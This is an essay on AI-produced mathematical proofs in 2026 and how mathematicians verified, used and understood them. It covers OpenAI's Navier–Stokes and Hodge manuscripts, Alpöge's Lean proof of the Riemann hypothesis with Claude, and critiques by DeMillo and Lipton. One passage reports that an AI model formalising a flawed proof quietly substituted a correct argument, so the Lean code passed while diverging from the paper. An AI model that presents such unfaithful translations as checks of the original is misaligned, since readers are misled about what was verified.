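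Within two weeks, by 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. James Maynard, at Oxford, also found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it.

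On 11 September, Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticised the AI companies in a joint statement. They argued that ideas conceived by AI come fully alive only if mathematicians develop them and fit them into the canon, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). In response, OpenAI set up an independent group to help review and spread its results, but the group has no say in how fast the company produces them.

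The Lean code does not guarantee that the paper is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Some mathematicians had hoped that it would, so that readers could study the paper without worrying about errors. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* begins with a small example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the written proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 when the right value is 1. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted its code even though the written proof was still wrong.

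Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the code in the Navier–Stokes work. The paper bounds the derivatives of one function up to order *m* using the derivatives of another up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the code requires derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves slightly less. In the paper's argument that two solutions must be identical, one estimate depends only on the size of their difference within a region. The estimate in the code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the code proves it in a different way.

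These mismatches are a natural result of how proofs are usually translated. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing tests whether the code keeps the original reasoning. If the written argument has a real error, the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. Their result covers the worst cases, so it is less worrying for any particular paper. People can still compare a paper with its code line by line, though this is slow.

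They do not claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So mathematicians have good grounds to accept the theorem, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper must still check the paper.

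Mathematicians have less reason than they used to for reading proofs to check them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that people who had to read a proof to confirm it also came to understand it, and calls results that skip this stage "verified but rootless". Verification may also be starting to come before publication. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on a rival Navier–Stokes proof, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

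### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, claiming to have solved 372 open problems in full or in part. The figures come from *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a hostile assessment by two computer scientists. The manuscripts cover seventeen branches of mathematics, including number theory and algebraic geometry. Lean had checked 162 of them, or 22 per cent, leaving 560 for people to read. OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several because of errors.

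Whether a result had been checked only partly explains whether mathematicians used it. Several people built on the checked results within weeks, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists some of them. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam, working independently, extended OpenAI's bound on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Harald Schilly reused parts of OpenAI's arguments about sets of distances in further proofs. Murphy used a result about the Riemann zeta function to prove theorems about class numbers, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in certain number systems.

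These people needed a Lean theorem they could rely on, and most of their work stayed inside Lean. Programmers use library functions in the same way, without reading the source. This counts as integration, but of the theorem more than of the ideas in its proof. Navot, Zuiddam and Schilly presumably had to study the arguments more closely, since they extended or reused them.

The October result on the zeta function established a region where the function has no zeros. Others refined or reproved it in Lean, and Murphy derived consequences from it. Six weeks later the proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a much larger region, so the work on improving the October result lost most of its value. Waiting can also be sensible, then, when results arrive this quickly.

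The manuscript whose uses mathematicians have discussed most was not checked in Lean. In it, OpenAI claimed to prove the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, for abelian varieties with complex multiplication. The conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, and asks which of their topological features come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside them. Abelian varieties are such shapes with an addition law, and those with complex multiplication have unusually many symmetries. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the result was one of two that OpenAI produced outside its fixed procedure. Combined with earlier theorems by James Milne, it would also settle the Tate conjecture, a related problem, for abelian varieties over finite fields.

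Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral number theorist in London, found that this proof bore directly on his research and spared him a number of technical difficulties, according to 72news' *FT* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. But he does not know whether anybody understands the proof even now, and he said this puts everyone in a very strange position. Late in November nobody had yet verified it, so Kim had integrated the result into his own work before his field had accepted it.

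Other manuscripts in the release also take the Hodge result as an input. This is a small case of AI-generated findings building on one another without waiting for people, and it carries the expected risk, since a mistake in the Hodge proof would undermine every manuscript that relies on it. (The release also included a paper on eight-dimensional varieties that OpenAI later withdrew. The Hodge manuscript does not cite it.)

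On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, rests on sound mathematics. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before publishing it. Withholding the proof keeps a possibly wrong argument out of circulation, but it also prevents anyone outside the committee from testing it, so the absorption lag for the result has not really begun.

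### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at every negative even number, and Riemann suggested that all its other zeros have real part ½ and so lie on a single vertical line. The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate.

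On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. He posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises the timeline in his note. Work began in earnest on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November when he and Claude combined several existing methods, and a proof of a more general version followed the next day. He had steered the research, he wrote, but Claude far outpaced him near the end. (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also repeats a remark about 250,000 pages of output, which nobody should take as the length of the proof.)

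The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November, one day later. They said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" that it was correct. Dozens of people had recompiled the files without finding an error, using several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published records of his own checks. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three minutes, and another, nanoda, took almost 28.

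They certified a specific formal statement that Mathlib already contained under the name RiemannHypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, and the American Institute of Mathematics includes it in a list of open problems, with "sorry" where the proof should go. Claude therefore could not have chosen an easier statement. Loeffler and Stoll's project had also tested the definition of the zeta function by proving known theorems about such functions. Sutherland then checked that the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

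The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It does not cover the many other L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same pattern, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Headlines about the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis can easily mislead readers about this limit.

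Part of the integration was immediate because mathematicians had long been proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Each of these lost its condition on the day the proof passed. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), a number-theory preprint from the same month, already cites Alpöge's announcement. It addresses whether the function has any repeated zeros, which the hypothesis leaves open.

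Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper on the proof, and he admits that it includes methods outside his speciality that he does not fully understand. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and he hopes to simplify and explain it. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the computer checks and by 22 November had posted a draft explanation for colleagues. Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, told *Scientific American* that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* includes his remark.

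The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider awarding the prize. Because no paper is in print yet, Alpöge cannot receive the money before late 2028. The delay is meant to give people time to find errors that the first readers missed. It is unlikely to slow research, because mathematicians can use a theorem without the institute's permission.

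### Proofs by people

A human proof of the same theorem allows an unusually direct comparison. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before November. Ravi Vakil, at Stanford University, announced it hours after Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through the draft at the end of November, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. They now know that the theorem is true, but the draft's argument could still be wrong. If it is correct, it may well teach them more than 17 million lines of code, because a person wrote it for other people to follow.

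Some human proofs have waited far longer. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician in Kyoto, posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. According to the conjecture, when whole numbers with no common factor satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Mochizuki had built his theory over many years, largely alone, and few specialists could follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix visited him and concluded that one crucial step did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal run by his institute published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists outside his circle remained unpersuaded.

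Scholze faced a similar shortage of readers in 2020, when nobody else knew the subject of one of his proofs well enough to be sure it was correct. He asked people who formalise mathematics to check it in Lean, and they had confirmed it half a year later, according to Spektrum. A Lean version of Mochizuki's proof could in principle settle whether the disputed step holds. If an attempt failed, though, his supporters could still blame the translation, and the argument over what he meant would resume.

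| Result | Made public | Acceptance | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki's abc proof | August 2012 | In dispute for more than a decade | Mostly within his circle |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September 2026 | Two weeks at most | Mathematicians had learned little from it by 22 September |
| OpenAI's Hodge result | 6 October 2026 | Not verified by late November | Simplified Kim's research, and other OpenAI manuscripts rely on it |
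| Alpöge's Riemann proof | 20 November 2026 | One day | Removed the condition from many theorems, but its methods are still unexplained |

Formal verification has shortened the time to acceptance for the results that went through it. Integration has not sped up nearly as much so far, but the evidence covers less than three months, which is too short to conclude that the ideas in these proofs will take years to be integrated.

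### The argument that an unread proof is not a proof

DeMillo and Lipton would object to the word "acceptance" in that table. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a theorem comes to count as true because people read its proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. They were arguing against the idea of proving computer programs correct. In 2026 they apply the argument to OpenAI's release. AI has made proofs very easy to produce, but human attention is as limited as ever, so the growing number of manuscripts makes the good ones harder to find. They conclude that a proof no person can read does not function as a proof.

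Part of their case is that a formal proof starts from fixed definitions, so it can be flawless and still not prove what mathematicians had in mind. In 1750 Leonhard Euler proposed that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for every solid with flat faces, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. The objection is serious for new results with new definitions, as Tao's inequality shows. It is weak against the Riemann proof, because people had written and published its statement in advance.

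They also say that believing a Lean proof means trusting the AI's reasoning, the translation into code, the compiler and the kernel. This overstates the trust required, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the AI produced it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the standard reply that a language model can keep generating candidate proofs, and its mistakes waste time at worst, as long as the checker works correctly.

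The July bug shows that a proof checker can fail. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. According to DeMillo and Lipton, however, the independent checker nanoda also missed that summer's errors because it shared a blind spot with Lean's kernel. Nanoda's approval of the Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, provide better evidence because there are formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Somebody had to check those proofs too, so DeMillo and Lipton are right that the regress never quite ends. But human referees also make mistakes, and several separately written checkers are a much stricter test than the two or three referees a journal would find for a long paper.

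DeMillo and Lipton cite OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts as further evidence that automated proving is fragile. They do not say whether any of those manuscripts had been verified in Lean. If none had, the withdrawals support the case for formal verification.

DeMillo and Lipton's strongest objection is about usefulness, and it applies even if the definitions, the checker and the proof are all perfect. They say that a proof is valuable because others can apply its techniques elsewhere, and that if a graduate student can learn nothing from a manuscript, its usefulness is effectively zero. "Zero" is too strong, given what Kim, Murphy and others have done with OpenAI's results. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, says that AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years and might otherwise never have known the answer to. But the objection does describe what happened to the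 Navier–Stokes paper in its first weeks. DeMillo and Lipton also report Tao's worry that undigested solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones, much as Thurston's theorems drove people out of the study of foliations.

They propose a test of integration that would cost AI companies very little. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings, so a company could choose one result and send someone to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. By his own account, Alpöge could not yet answer every question about his proof, but failing the test would not make the proof any less correct.

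The certification of the Riemann proof was partly a social process, which supports DeMillo and Lipton. Dozens of people compared files, posted their records and agreed on a public statement. They checked the statement of the theorem, the axioms and the checkers, but none of them had to read the argument. People still decided what to believe, but on different grounds from those DeMillo and Lipton had in mind in 1979.

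Others are trying to shift effort towards explanation. Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which teams would use AI to solve open problems, and about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that organisers and critics then agreed that teams would instead look for new proofs of old results, and that some teams would get two months of mentoring to revise and write up their work. One organiser has been collecting published proofs that are long and hard to understand.

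### Millions of checked steps and Stent's criterion

Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge. A Lean proof starts from definitions that mathematicians accept and proceeds by logical steps, each simple enough for a small program to check. On a literal reading of his definition, a theorem with a Lean proof would hardly ever be premature.

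Stent surely meant steps that a specialist could follow. Reading Alpöge's code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 603 days. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) notes that it is unclear in what sense mathematicians know a theorem if none of them has read the proof. It predicts that summaries and papers for human readers will matter more than verification, since libraries maintained by AI agents grow faster than anyone can read them.

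The style of AI-written proofs is a problem as well as their length. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI tends to build an argument up from basic elements where a mathematician would cite an established theorem. People prove such theorems partly to save effort later. A proof built this way may be connected to the foundations of mathematics but bypass much of what specialists know, which is closer than the foundations to what Stent meant by canonical knowledge. Alpöge's proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to supply any standard mathematics it needs that Mathlib lacks, which probably accounts for some of its length.

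Stent's criterion also applies to a discovery's implications. Mathematicians had spent generations working out what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so the theorem was connected to canonical knowledge before anyone had proved it. If anything about Alpöge's result is premature, it is the method. In March, Tao had said that one reason to value the problem was that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Alpöge describes his proof as a combination of existing methods, which would make a new connection more likely. Specialists in each area might then absorb the proof fairly quickly once somebody shows them where their part fits. At the end of November, the proof was still too long and too rough for anybody to tell.
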